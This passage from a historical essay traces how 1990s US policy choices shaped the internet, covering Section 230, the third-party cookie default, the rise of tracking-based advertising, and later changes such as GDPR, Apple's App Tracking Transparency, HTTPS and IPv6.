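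Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii introduced the proposal as a separate bill in June 1994. It would have required telecommunications networks, apart from broadcasters, to reserve capacity for free use by schools, libraries, public broadcasters, governments and certain nonprofits. *Inouye bill would reserve capacity on infohighway* (Behrens, 1994) reports that the bill named 20 per cent as an appropriate share but let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) require less. The bill also set up a fund to help these groups use the capacity, and the FCC could end the reservation once they no longer faced economic and technical barriers to using the networks. The television stations had drafted the underlying proposal with two advocacy groups, the Media Access Project and People for the American Way. Signatories included the teachers' union, the Consumer Federation of America and the U.S. Catholic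 Conference, and Inouye counted about 100 supporting organisations.

Telephone and cable companies declined to appear at the hearing on 22 June. In written testimony described in *Inouye bill gets raves, but powerful telecom firms hold their tongues* (Behrens, 1994), the telephone industry's association valued the reserved capacity at $100 billion, called the bill an unconstitutional taking of property and warned that it would discourage investment. It preferred a fund, paid for by all telecommunications companies, to bring advanced services to schools, hospitals and libraries. The cable industry added, in comments in the record of the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 2195, the National Public Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 1994* (1994), that the bill violated the First Amendment by favouring some speakers over others. Congress's legal researchers thought the bill would probably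 survive a court challenge.

In August the committee put a much weaker version into the Senate's main telecommunications bill. Current's *Senate trims 'public lane' on infopike* (1994) listed the changes:

- The maximum share fell from 20 to 5 per cent.
- Users would pay the extra cost of carrying their traffic.
- Cable systems were exempt.
- State, local and tribal governments lost their place among the users.

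By late September the main bill's sponsor had declared it dead, and ACRL's *Washington Hotline* (1994), a newsletter for librarians, reported that he and Gore blamed the regional Bell telephone companies. Those companies opposed a bill that would have reorganised their whole industry, so it is hard to tell how much the reserved capacity contributed to its defeat. Republicans took control of both houses of Congress in January 1995, and few members there supported the idea.

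### The Telecommunications Act and Section 230

The new Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. Its model was the court-ordered break-up of AT&T in the 1980s, after which long-distance prices fell rapidly. The Act let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets. According to a summary in the U.S. Senate's *Hearing on Spectrum Reform*, it also extended advanced services to schools, libraries and hospitals. That was close to what the telephone industry had offered in 1994 in place of Inouye's bill. The nonprofits got cheaper access to private networks but no guaranteed share of them.

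Section 230, the part of the Act that later mattered most to the web, drew little attention. It settled who is responsible when a user of an online service posts something defamatory, which two New York courts had left unclear.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop. CompuServe had not reviewed a newsletter before carrying it, so it was not liable for a defamatory item it neither knew nor had reason to know about. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous Prodigy user had accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as suitable for families, screened messages for offensive words and removed some posts. A state judge held that this made it a publisher, like a newspaper, and so responsible for what its users wrote. The two rulings meant that a company took on less legal risk if it did not moderate its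 service.

Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to remove this penalty. Under its first main provision, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of material that somebody else provides. Someone defamed by a forum post can sue its author, but usually cannot sue the forum. The second main provision protects services from liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal prosecution or intellectual property claims.

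Senator James Exon made a rival proposal to criminalize sending indecent material to minors online. The Senate approved it 84 to 16 in June 1995, and the House approved the Cox–Wyden amendment 420 to 4 in August. Congress then enacted both. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*, but Section 230 remained in force.

Courts could still have taken a middle course by reading Section 230 as protecting a service only until somebody complained, much as a bookseller becomes liable after learning that a book is defamatory. Kenneth Zeran, whose telephone number an anonymous user had attached to offensive advertisements on America Online, argued for this reading. A federal appeals court rejected it in November 1997, reasoning that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed, so judges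 did much to settle the meaning of a law that Congress had written in a few months and has amended only narrowly since.

### Private-sector leadership

On the day Clinton signed the Act, John Perry Barlow published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation with Kapor and John Gilmore. He told the world's governments that "you have no sovereignty where we gather." His immediate target was Exon's indecency provision, but the declaration also expressed a wider belief that online communities could govern themselves and that the state had little to contribute. Yet the American government had sponsored the network until nine months earlier.

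In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the historian Fred Turner traced this belief to the communes of the 1960s. Some people around Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* had hoped that small-scale tools and shared consciousness would make politics unnecessary. In the 1980s and 1990s they carried that hope over to networked computers, through online forums, business consulting and *Wired* magazine. Turner showed that this brought them close to free-market Republicans, who distrusted government for different reasons. This history helps explain why the people who expected the most from the technology showed so little demand for a public internet. It explains less about the NSF, where officials had made their plans several years before Barlow wrote.

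The Clinton administration reached a milder version of the same position. On 1 July 1997 it published the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, an effort led by the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. The first of its five principles was that "the private sector should lead." Governments were to avoid undue restrictions and, where they had to act, keep the law simple and predictable. For privacy, the administration preferred industry codes to a general statute. The European Union had taken a different approach in 1995, adopting a directive that gave people rights over their personal data. The Framework had no legal force, so Congress could still legislate, and in 1998 it passed a privacy law for children under 13. The lack of a general privacy law mattered for advertising and tracking, which were then just becoming a business.

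Private leadership did not always produce competition. The NSF had put a single contractor, Network Solutions, in charge of registering internet addresses such as those ending in ".com". Kesan and Shah report that a buyer paid $3.9 million for the firm in 1995 and that its market value later reached $21 billion. Several alternative systems were working by 1996, but the government left Network Solutions in place while arranging a handover to a new private body, ICANN.

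Copyright law developed differently from defamation law. By September 1994 a Clinton administration working group was holding hearings on a draft report about copyright online. Library associations told it that if owners received wider rights, users should receive wider exceptions too. The group's final report in 1995 largely sided with owners and opposed a special exemption for online services. Telephone companies and internet providers objected, and the bills based on the report stalled. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Clinton signed in October 1998, was a compromise. As the owners had wanted, it banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, with some exceptions. It also protected services that hosted infringing material, as long as they removed the material promptly after a complaint.

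This complaint-based system closely resembles the one that the appeals court had refused to read into Section 230 a year earlier. The same companies operated under this system and Section 230 at the same time, so it is hard to argue that the technology of the 1990s required either one.

### Was a public internet available?

The writer Ben Tarnoff made the best-known case that the United States lost a better internet in these years. Speaking to Hendrix (2022) in *Internet for the People*, Tarnoff accepted that the government had always planned to privatise the network, but objected to the speed and the terms. Telecommunications lobbyists claimed that only full private control could bring the internet to everyone. Tarnoff called this "a false choice" and cited Inouye's bill as the main evidence that there were alternatives. In a later interview with Harloe (2023), Tarnoff said that private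 companies were already in charge by the time most people went online, so the arrangement came to seem natural.

The opposing view is that private money and competition turned a research network into a mass medium. A review in Reason magazine praised the economist Shane Greenstein's history of the commercial internet for showing how privatisation let the internet reach more people and generate new services on a large scale.

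The early growth figures give neither side much support. The number of networks connected to NSFNET rose from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995, according to *NSFNET final*, the project's closing report. The network could plainly grow very fast under public sponsorship. But IBM and MCI subsidised the backbone throughout, MCI partly because it had laid far more fibre-optic cable than it could fill and wanted the traffic. The NSF had also never tried to connect tens of millions of homes. Growth on that scale probably needed private investment, at least in the United States, but not necessarily on the particular terms that carriers received.

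Tarnoff's case is strongest on those terms and weaker on Inouye's bill. The NSF had finished its design a year before Inouye introduced the bill, so the backbone would have passed to private companies anyway. The bill's supporters were thinking largely of cable and telephone networks that would bring video into homes. Capacity on those networks would be scarce, and the owner would decide who could use it. On the internet as it developed, any library with a connection could publish a website, so the FCC might well have concluded that the barriers had gone and ended the reservation. The fund could have made more difference, since it would have given public institutions money to spend on the new networks, but the bill did not say how much.

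*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) stresses that the internet's publicly designed protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, survived commercialisation. An NSF manager had chosen those protocols for NSFNET in 1985, and private carriers kept them because everyone's equipment already used them.

People at the time had some good warnings. Kahin noted in a 1990 report that private providers were going after large cities, where connections were cheap to build, and critics of ANS warned about monopoly in 1991. Both problems were familiar from the telephone industry. Kesan and Shah argue that the NSF could also have built in more security and privacy when it redesigned the network, but those subjects played little part in the dispute at the time.

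### How long each choice stayed open

The dates below run from the point at which an alternative had a definite form to the decision that ruled it out.

| Decision | Main alternative | Period | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use of the backbone | Research traffic only | 1988 to October 1992 | About 4 years |
| Who provides the backbone | A nonprofit operator, or subsidies to users | 1989 to May 1993 | About 4 years |
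| Public share of new networks | Up to 20 per cent reserved, free of charge | January to September 1994 | About 8 months |
| Liability for users' posts | Liability after a complaint | October 1991 to November 1997 | About 6 years |
| Copyright online | Wider exceptions to match wider rights | September 1994 to October 1998 | About 4 years |
| Privacy in online commerce | A general privacy law | From 1995 | Still open in 1998 |

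Outsiders often had less time than this. The public could comment on the design of the new backbone only after June 1992, which left eleven months. Congress wrote Section 230 within nine months of the Prodigy ruling.

Most of these periods are closer to Kingdon's policy windows than to periods when the technology itself was open to change. The proposal to reserve capacity failed in 1994 because a bill collapsed and an election followed, and no technical barrier stopped Congress from trying again. Interconnection is the clearest case of delay itself making change harder. In 1993 the NSF could have written fair interconnection terms into contracts that carriers were eager to win. Later Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, could not get the big carriers to attend talks about interconnection. Governments still had some power, and in 1998 American and European regulators made MCI sell its internet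 business before merging with WorldCom.

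## How did advertising and tracking become the web's business model?

Because Congress passed no general privacy law in the 1990s, browser makers, websites and advertising companies largely decided among themselves how much the web would record about its users. Advertising became the usual way to pay for a website within a few years of the first banner ad. But tracking people across sites to choose which ads to show them didn't become standard practice among the largest companies until about 2009, and it had been losing ground for several years before that.

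### Cookies

On the early web, a browser requested a page from a server, received it and disconnected. The server did not link the browser's next request to the previous one, so an online shop could not easily keep track of what a customer had put in the basket. In 1994 Lou Montulli, a programmer at the browser company Netscape, solved this with the cookie, a short piece of text that a server sends with a page. The browser stores the text and returns it whenever it contacts the same server again. Often the text is only a number, which the server looks up in its own records.

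Lou Montulli told Kihn (2019), in *Lou Montulli the Man Who Invented the Browser Cookie*, that he made cookies for a shopping cart, not for advertising. Netscape's programmers wanted sites to remember their visitors without letting anyone track them. A browser therefore returns a cookie only to the site that set it, or to closely related ones, so a newspaper's site cannot read a shop's cookies.

That protection has a gap, because a single page can contain images from several companies' servers. Kristol (2001), in *HTTP Cookies*, explains how an advertising company can use this:

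1. A reader opens a page on a news site. The page includes an ad, which the browser fetches automatically from the advertising company's server.
2. The advertising company sends the ad with a cookie, say the number 4127. The browser normally reports which page the ad is on, so the company records that 4127 read that article.
3. The next day the same person visits a shop that uses the same advertising company. The browser fetches another ad and returns the number 4127.
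4. The company adds the shop's page to the record for 4127 and can choose the next ad accordingly.

Engineers call this a third-party cookie, because it comes from neither the reader nor the site the reader chose to visit. The record has no name on it at first. If the reader later buys something and the shop passes on their name and address, the company can attach these to everything it has already recorded.

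### The advertising networks

AT&T ran the first banner ad in 1994 on HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine, according to MIT Press Reader's *A History of the Data-Tracked User*. Advertising networks, companies that deliver ads to many websites at once, made tracking practical on a large scale. The most important was DoubleClick, which incorporated in January 1996.

In *Profit over Privacy* (2021), the fullest account of these companies, the media historian Matthew Crain argues that tracking was a political and commercial choice of the 1990s, which became harder to reverse "once momentum and capital accrued". Investors covered the networks' large losses, and many of the networks' customers were internet start-ups also spending investors' money.

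The book's chapter *Surveillance Advertising Takes Shape* reports that DoubleClick grew from about 30 publishers to 570 by the end of 1998. Established advertisers still wanted proof that the web could sell their products. On most campaigns, fewer than one in a hundred people who saw a banner clicked on it. In the summer of 1998, more than 400 business leaders met in Cincinnati at the invitation of Procter & Gamble, one of the world's largest advertisers. By one estimate, those at the meeting controlled $50 billion a year in advertising, more than 25 times what all advertisers spent online that year.

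Tracking grew partly because web advertising was working badly, and advertising networks responded by collecting more data. In 1999 DoubleClick introduced a service that recognised people who had visited a shop's website without buying anything and showed them the shop's ads on other sites.

### A default that browser makers ignored

Engineers had tried to restrict third-party cookies before most of this happened. In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet, set up a small group to turn Netscape's cookies into a standard. David Kristol of Bell Labs led it, and Montulli was a member. In February 1996 the group drafted a rule requiring browsers to block third-party cookies. Browsers could offer a setting to accept them, but it had to be off by default.

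The group had essentially finished by July 1996, but the IETF's procedures delayed publication of the standard, RFC 2109, until February 1997. By then advertising networks were common, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had barely existed when the group began, had 20 to 30 per cent of the browser market.

The networks had not known about the rule and protested as soon as they learned of it. In March, Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick wrote that turning the cookies off by default was "basically equivalent to not allowing them at all", because 99 per cent of people would see no reason to change the setting. Supporters replied that the networks could still deliver ads but could not use a person's browsing history to choose them. Yaron Goland of Microsoft thought the rule might hurt small websites that depended on advertising. Another critic had warned in 1996 that sites would switch to harder-to-detect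 ways of sharing information. Kristol concedes that other tracking techniques existed, and that a large site could still profile its own visitors. The rule would probably have made tracking across sites harder and less complete, without ending it.

Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default. Netscape added a setting to refuse them, but users had to find it. The IETF could not force anyone to follow its standards, and Kristol found the companies' choice unsurprising because both were giving their browsers away to win market share while selling server software to businesses. Those businesses wanted to advertise, and the advertising networks wanted to target their ads. Kristol was a party to the dispute, but his explanation fits what both companies did.

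The standard also had a technical problem. When a server sent a cookie in the new format, Netscape's browser took the cookie's name and value from the first item, while Explorer took them from the last item it did not recognise. The group eventually decided that servers should send new cookies separately from old ones. But neither websites nor browser makers had much reason to adopt the new cookies before the other did. The revised standard appeared in October 2000, and the major companies largely ignored it too.

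The format had thus become hard to change in the way David described for typewriters, because browsers and websites had to match. By contrast, either company could have changed the default setting in its next release without breaking shopping carts. The obstacle was the risk of angering paying customers, which grew as more of them came to rely on the networks.

The default was open for about thirteen months, measured from the first draft of the rule to the networks' protests, or two and a half years, measured from the first release of Netscape's browser in September 1994. Kristol believed the delay did real damage. But Netscape would have had the same reason to please businesses whenever the standard appeared, so it might have ignored an earlier version too. The default remained technically easy to change, and some browser makers did change it much later.

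### Who knew enough to object?

Kristol's group knew almost nothing about advertising networks when it wrote the rule. Koen Holtman, a Dutch computer scientist, gave the clearest warning. He worked out for himself that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles, and he persuaded the group that Europeans in particular would object. The 1995 European directive required people's informed consent to collect their data, which seemed to make such cookies illegal in Europe.

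According to Crain, American government analysts also warned in 1994 that a market-based system would push companies to collect data indiscriminately, and that users would have little choice if a few large companies came to dominate. In 1996 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, published a report on how marketers were targeting children online. Levine (2024), then an official at the Federal Trade Commission, recalled in a lecture that in the late 1990s the law professor Joel Reidenberg called self-regulation "pure sophistry" and the market in personal data a "classic case of market failure".

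In 1997, though, when people asked Kristol whether he knew of any actual violations of privacy, he had to say no. Evidence emerged in January 2000, when news reports revealed that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge and intended to sell them. DoubleClick had by then merged with Abacus Direct, which held records of catalogue purchases.

So a few people had described the harm and written a workable remedy about four years before there was a public scandal. This is good evidence that people acting inside the window could have known enough, at least about profiling, but not that they foresaw everything critics now blame on tracking. For example, Crain also holds the advertising platforms partly responsible for the decline of American newspapers, and that decline is not part of Kristol's account of the debate.

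### The privacy law that Congress did not pass

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began studying online privacy in 1995 and at first hoped that companies would regulate themselves. In 1998 it surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites. Of the 111 most popular, 97 per cent collected personal information and 71 per cent disclosed something about what they did with it (FTC press release). The agency concluded that self-regulation had not yet taken hold, but the only law it asked Congress for was one on children's privacy, which Congress passed four months later, in 1998 (FTC statement to legislators, 1999).

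That speed shows that Congress could regulate data collection when it wanted to. For adults, the FTC negotiated a voluntary code with the advertising networks under the name Network Advertising Initiative. Meanwhile, the Abacus scandal had led DoubleClick to retreat. In *The High Cost of Net Privacy*, O'Connor (2000), DoubleClick's chief executive, announced that the company had put its plan to match names with browsing records on hold until there were government and industry standards.

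In May 2000 the FTC changed its mind about self-regulation. The FTC (2000) reported that only 20 per cent of the busiest sites met all four of its basic principles, which were to tell people what a site collects, give them a choice, let them see their data and keep it secure. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress to make these principles law. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, calling the report "embarrassingly flawed" and its recommendation sweeping (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*). Senator Fritz Hollings introduced a bill that would have required sites to get permission before collecting information, according to Nextgov's *FTC, senator seek online privacy rules* (2000). In June the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the advertising networks themselves, *Online Profiling and Privacy* (2000).

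None of this became law. Nathalie Maréchal, a privacy advocate, told Hendrix (2022), in *The Privacy Imperative*, that the country almost got privacy legislation, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 derailed it by making surveillance a national priority. The attacks probably did end the discussion, but by then Congress had gone almost sixteen months without acting on the FTC's recommendation. Crain puts more weight on lobbying by marketers and advertising companies, who saw a requirement for prior consent as a threat to their business. In October 2001, the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, also said that the agency would increase enforcement of existing law instead of seeking new legislation.

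Europe gives some idea of what a law might have done. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the Senate that DoubleClick had pursued its profiling plan in the United States but not in Europe (EPIC testimony). But common browsers accepted third-party cookies in Europe too, and European data-protection officials were still complaining about this in 1999. The directive seems to have discouraged the most intrusive use of the data without changing the technology that collected it.

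### When did Google change?

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) gives a later and more famous starting point, Google in 2001. Internet shares had collapsed, and investors were pressing the company to make money. Google had kept records of how people searched, mainly to improve its search engine, and it began using them to predict which ads people would click.

Crain objects that this makes tracking look like a sudden departure by one company, when DoubleClick had been doing it for years. The last chapter of Crain's book, *The Legacy of the Dot-com Era*, also describes early Google as almost the opposite of DoubleClick. Its ads were contextual, meaning they depended on what a person was looking at. Someone searching for Yellowstone National Park, for example, might see ads for nearby campsites. Advertisers bid for ad space and paid only when somebody clicked.

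Zuboff and Crain are partly describing different things. Zuboff includes any use of people's behaviour to predict what they will do next, while Crain means profiles of individuals built across websites, which is closer to what Kristol's group had tried to prevent. By Crain's definition, tracking began before 2001 and Google adopted it after 2001.

Google's early success also makes it hard to argue that tracking had locked in by 2000. The number of publishers working with DoubleClick had grown more than tenfold by the end of 1998, which in the simple urn model would leave the outcome about 90 per cent settled. But within a few years of the crash, search advertising took more than 40 per cent of American spending on web ads, and the share going to targeted banners fell from over half to about 30 per cent. In 2005 a private equity firm bought DoubleClick for $1.1 billion, roughly a tenth of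 its peak value.

DoubleClick's technology and customers survived, however, and the company delivered more targeted banners in each of 2001 and 2002 than in any year before the crash. By the middle of the decade, Google's search business was so large that the company needed another market to deliver the growth shareholders expected, and social networks such as Facebook were gathering personal information that Google lacked. Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in 2007 and completed the purchase in March 2008. A year later it began choosing ads based on the sites people had visited, and did so by default for everyone. A spokesperson said that asking users to opt in "goes against the economic model of the internet".

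That would have been a strange thing to say in 2003, when Google, the most successful advertising company on the web, did not depend on such profiles. By 2009 all its main rivals used them. The FTC had approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick by four votes to one, observing that the privacy concerns applied to the whole online advertising market. The search engine DuckDuckGo still makes money from contextual ads alone, but it is tiny compared with Google. Tracking seems to have become something a large advertising company could not easily refuse about thirteen years after DoubleClick's founding.

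### Micropayments, subscriptions and public money

The choice of advertising came earlier. In 2014 Ethan Zuckerman, who had worked in the 1990s at Tripod, which hosted personal web pages, apologised for helping to invent the pop-up ad. He called advertising "the original sin of the Web", a phrase that *20 years is plenty* (Rosenberg, 2014) quotes at the start of a reply. Tripod had tried many ways of making money, including subscriptions, but Zuckerman recalled in *The Internet's Original Sin* that advertising was "the business model that got us funded". Start-ups had to persuade investors that their ads would one day be worth more than everyone else's, and the obvious way was to promise better targeting. Zuckerman's testimony is useful on investors, because he had to please them, but less useful as evidence of what users would have paid for.

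Micropayments, in which a reader pays a few cents for a page, failed even though nobody banned them. The web's designers reserved an error code for "payment required" but never agreed on how to use it. DigiCash, the best-known company offering electronic money for small purchases, went bankrupt in 1998. Sceptics argued that people dislike deciding whether each page is worth a cent. Yet in France, users of Minitel, a network of home terminals that predated the web, had paid for services by the minute since the 1980s. The telephone company added the charges to their bills and passed on a share to the providers. People would evidently pay small sums when paying was effortless, but no company on the web had a billing relationship with nearly every user and every site.

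Users paid for some subscriptions and refused others. The online magazine *Slate* began charging $19.95 a year in 1998, attracted about 20,000 subscribers and stopped charging within a year. *The Wall Street Journal* charged for its website from 1996 and had several hundred thousand subscribers by 2000. America Online, which sold access to the internet along with its own material, grew from two million subscribers in 1995 to more than 29 million in 2001. People were less willing to pay for general reading when similar material was free. Some of it was free because investors were covering the losses, which supports Crain's view that the boom undermined other ways of making money. But free material would have been hard to compete with even without the boom.

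Public funding had the least chance to be tested fairly in the United States. When O'Connor wrote that targeted ads kept the internet free, TV Technology's *Giving Up Privacy for a ‘Free’ Internet* replied that he had ignored the public money that created the internet. But after Inouye's bill died in 1994, no comparable proposal to fund noncommercial websites came before Congress. In Britain, the BBC opened a large website in 1997 and paid for it with the television licence fee. This suggests public funding could work where an institution already had the money, though it would not have paid for most of the web.

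Morris (2026) argues in *The Myth of the Unwanted Internet* that users chose the present internet through their behaviour, and asks what better alternative anyone blocked. He is largely right about paying for websites, since companies offered paid options and most people preferred free ones. He also credits entrepreneurs with making the web safe enough for commerce, and argues that defences against spam and automated attacks depend on collecting users' data. But two of his main early examples, encrypted connections and eBay's ratings of buyers and sellers, did not require tracking people across unrelated sites.

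The IETF's rule on tracking was a specific alternative that would have left both advertising and online shopping in place, but the browser makers declined to adopt it. Users had little say. A 2001 study found that they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies over a billion page views. Merriman had predicted in 1997 that 99 per cent of people would keep whichever setting the browser makers chose. If he was right, nearly all users would also have kept a default that refused third-party cookies, so the low rejection rate does not show that they consented to tracking.

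## How much of the internet was changed after the 1990s?

Some browser makers eventually adopted the default that Kristol's group drafted in 1996. Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies since March 2020, twenty-four years after the draft, but Google's Chrome, the most widely used browser, still accepts them. Later efforts to change the internet's security, its laws and the power of its largest companies had similarly uneven results. One of the biggest changes took only about four years once it was under way, but others remain unfinished after thirty.

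### Europe's privacy law

The European Union replaced its 1995 directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent, and regulators can fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. A 2009 European rule already required websites to ask before storing most cookies, and the GDPR raised the standard for what counts as consent. Most people know the GDPR from the consent banners that followed.

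The GDPR had less effect on tracking than its reputation suggests. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg counted the outside technology companies, such as advertising networks, that more than 27,000 websites were using. The average number per site fell by about 15 per cent in the week after the law took effect, but was back to its old level by the end of 2018. The market also became more concentrated at first, because websites were quicker to drop small companies than large ones such as Google.

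Counts of companies do not show how many people refused consent. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a firm that collected data from travel websites, and found that the GDPR cut the number of consumers it could observe by about 12.5 per cent. Those who remained were easier to track over time, probably because many of those who opted out had previously been deleting their cookies, which made each of them look like a series of new visitors.

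Enforcement was slow. When the GDPR took effect, Facebook (now Meta) stopped relying on consent for personalised ads and argued that the ads were part of its contract with users. The Irish regulator rejected this in January 2023 and fined Meta €390 million. Meta then asked Europeans either to accept personalised ads or to pay for a subscription, and in April 2025 the European Commission ruled that this broke a newer law, the Digital Markets Act. Late that year, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, Meta agreed to let users choose to share less data without paying, starting in January 2026.

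### Apple's prompt

Apple acted faster, and without a new law. ITPro's *Meta says Apple's iOS privacy changes will cost it $10 billion* describes App Tracking Transparency, a feature Apple added to the iPhone's software in April 2021. Apps must now ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the person refuses, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier, a number that serves much the same purpose as a third-party cookie.

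In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's change would cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" that year. That was roughly 9 per cent of Meta's 2021 advertising revenue, which Fortune (2022) reported as about $115 billion. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter. But the press coverage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Facebook Stock Tanks* (2022) called the figure "merely a best guess", and Meta was warning investors about several other problems at the time and had an obvious reason to blame Apple. Meta's advertising revenue fell by about 1 per cent in 2022, then rose to about $132 billion in 2023.

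Apple's prompt therefore moved a lot of money without ending Meta's business model, which also uses data on what people do inside Meta's own apps. Google was less exposed because its search ads depend mainly on what people type. Fox Business' *Facebook feels $10 Billion sting from Apple’s privacy push* reports that Google's search revenue rose 36 per cent in the last quarter of 2021.

Apple could afford the change because it earns most of its money from devices. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, could also afford to restrict cookies. Both organisations received large payments from Google for making it their default search engine, and that income did not depend on third-party cookies. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and in 2022 it began keeping each site's cookies separate, so advertising companies could no longer use them to recognise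 a reader across sites.

### Why Google kept the cookies

In January 2020 Google said it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. It was already developing replacements, known together as the Privacy Sandbox. With these, Chrome itself would infer a user's interests and share only limited information about them with advertisers. Fortune (2024) reports that Google dropped the first of these tools, which digital rights campaigners thought would worsen discrimination, and replaced it with another.

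Rival advertising companies complained instead that without cookies they would know much less about people, while Google would still have its records from search and YouTube. Britain's competition authority shared their concern, and Google postponed the removal to 2023, then to late 2024 and then to early 2025. In July 2024 it gave up on removal. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Chrome would instead ask users to make "an informed choice". PPC Land points out that Google abandoned that idea too in April 2025, five days after a court ruled that it held illegal monopolies in advertising technology.

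In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) confirmed that Chrome would keep its existing approach to cookies. Google also decided to retire most of the replacement tools, citing "low levels of adoption". Advertisers had little reason to switch to them while the old cookies still worked.

Netscape could have changed the same default in 1997 at the risk of annoying some customers. By the time Google tried, thousands of companies had built their businesses on third-party cookies, and a regulator was supervising the change to protect them from Google. This is good evidence that the default had become harder to change, but the difficulty depended heavily on who owned the browser. Safari and Firefox made the change while Google was still postponing it. It is unclear how much Google regretted failing, since it was the largest seller of the advertising that used the cookies.

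### The Morris worm

The classic example, the Morris worm, only partly supports another common belief about the early internet, that its designers trusted one another, neglected security and left everyone else with the flaws. A 2025 report on AI policy for California's governor draws on this history.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It had several ways in:

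- A common email program had a testing feature that let a distant computer send it commands in place of an address. Many administrators had left the feature on.
- Another program, which reported who was logged in, set aside a fixed amount of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent one that was too long. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory and made the computer run the worm's own instructions, an attack known as a buffer overflow.
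- The worm guessed simple passwords, and took advantage of computers that let each other's users log in without one.

Morris designed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could fake the answer, so he made one copy in seven keep running regardless. This left so many copies running that infected machines slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, though this figure began as a guess.

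Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere circulated fixes within days, and the Defense Department funded an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks. None of the security holes was in the internet's basic protocols, so each administrator could fix a machine without waiting for anyone else.

The underlying mistake was much harder to get rid of. The programming language C, in which much of the world's basic software is written, does not check whether data fits in the memory set aside for it. Two of the most disruptive later worms, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003, also used buffer overflows. In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70 per cent of the security flaws it fixed each year were errors in handling memory. But Google reported in 2024 that such errors had fallen from 76 to 24 per cent of the security flaws in Android, its phone software, in five years, mainly because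 programmers were writing new code in safer languages, though they left most of the old code unchanged.

### Encrypting the web

Early web pages crossed the network as plain text, so anyone who controlled a connection could read or alter them. Netscape introduced encryption for web pages in 1995, and pages that use it have addresses beginning with "https". To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a file from an organisation that browsers trust, confirming that an encryption key belongs to that site. Banks and shops bought certificates, but most other sites did not, because a certificate could cost from a few dollars to several hundred a year and somebody had to install and renew it by hand.

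After twenty years most page loads were still unencrypted. That changed very quickly, according to measurements from Firefox users that Mozilla collected:

| Date | Page loads using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Start of 2016 | About 40% |
| Start of 2017 | 46% |
| End of 2017 | 67% |
| End of 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate provider whose founders included people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, opened to the public in December 2015. It issued certificates for free and automated the process of getting and installing them. A program on the website's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the address, for example by publishing a file that Let's Encrypt has specified. The program then installs the certificate and renews it every few months.

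Free certificates were one of several reasons encryption spread. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures made mass surveillance a public issue, and in 2014 Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. In July 2018 Chrome started labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure". These effects are difficult to separate. Free certificates probably mattered most to small sites, since large companies could always afford certificates. Large companies probably had more to fear from a warning beside their name.

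HTTPS is the clearest exception to the claim that change gets harder as a technology ages, because encrypting the whole web was almost certainly easier in 2016 than it would have been in 1996. In 1995 American export rules limited the strength of encryption in browsers sold abroad, a patent covered one of the main encryption methods, and encryption noticeably slowed computers. In 2000 the patent expired and the United States relaxed the export rules, and faster processors later made the slowdown trivial.

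### New addresses and safer routes

Two other technical changes were much slower. Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and the original format allows only about 4.3 billion of them. In December 1995, engineers published a replacement, IPv6, which allows vastly more. Seventeen years later, less than 1 per cent of Google's users were connecting over it (Internet Society, 2014). When the figure passed 8 per cent, York wrote in *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6* (2015) that IPv6 was "just going to happen". The share first reached 50 per cent in spring 2026, according to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). The Internet Society found large differences between countries, from 73 per cent in France to 10 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Egypt.

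IPv6 adoption was slow because the old and new address formats are incompatible. A device with only a new address cannot talk directly to one with only an old address, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep the old format running or pay for equipment that translates. Engineers had also found a workaround in the 1990s that lets a whole household or office share one old address, which eased the shortage and removed much of the reason to switch. Like the two-digit years that David described, the workaround has continuing drawbacks, including the need for extra equipment and more trouble connecting two home computers directly.

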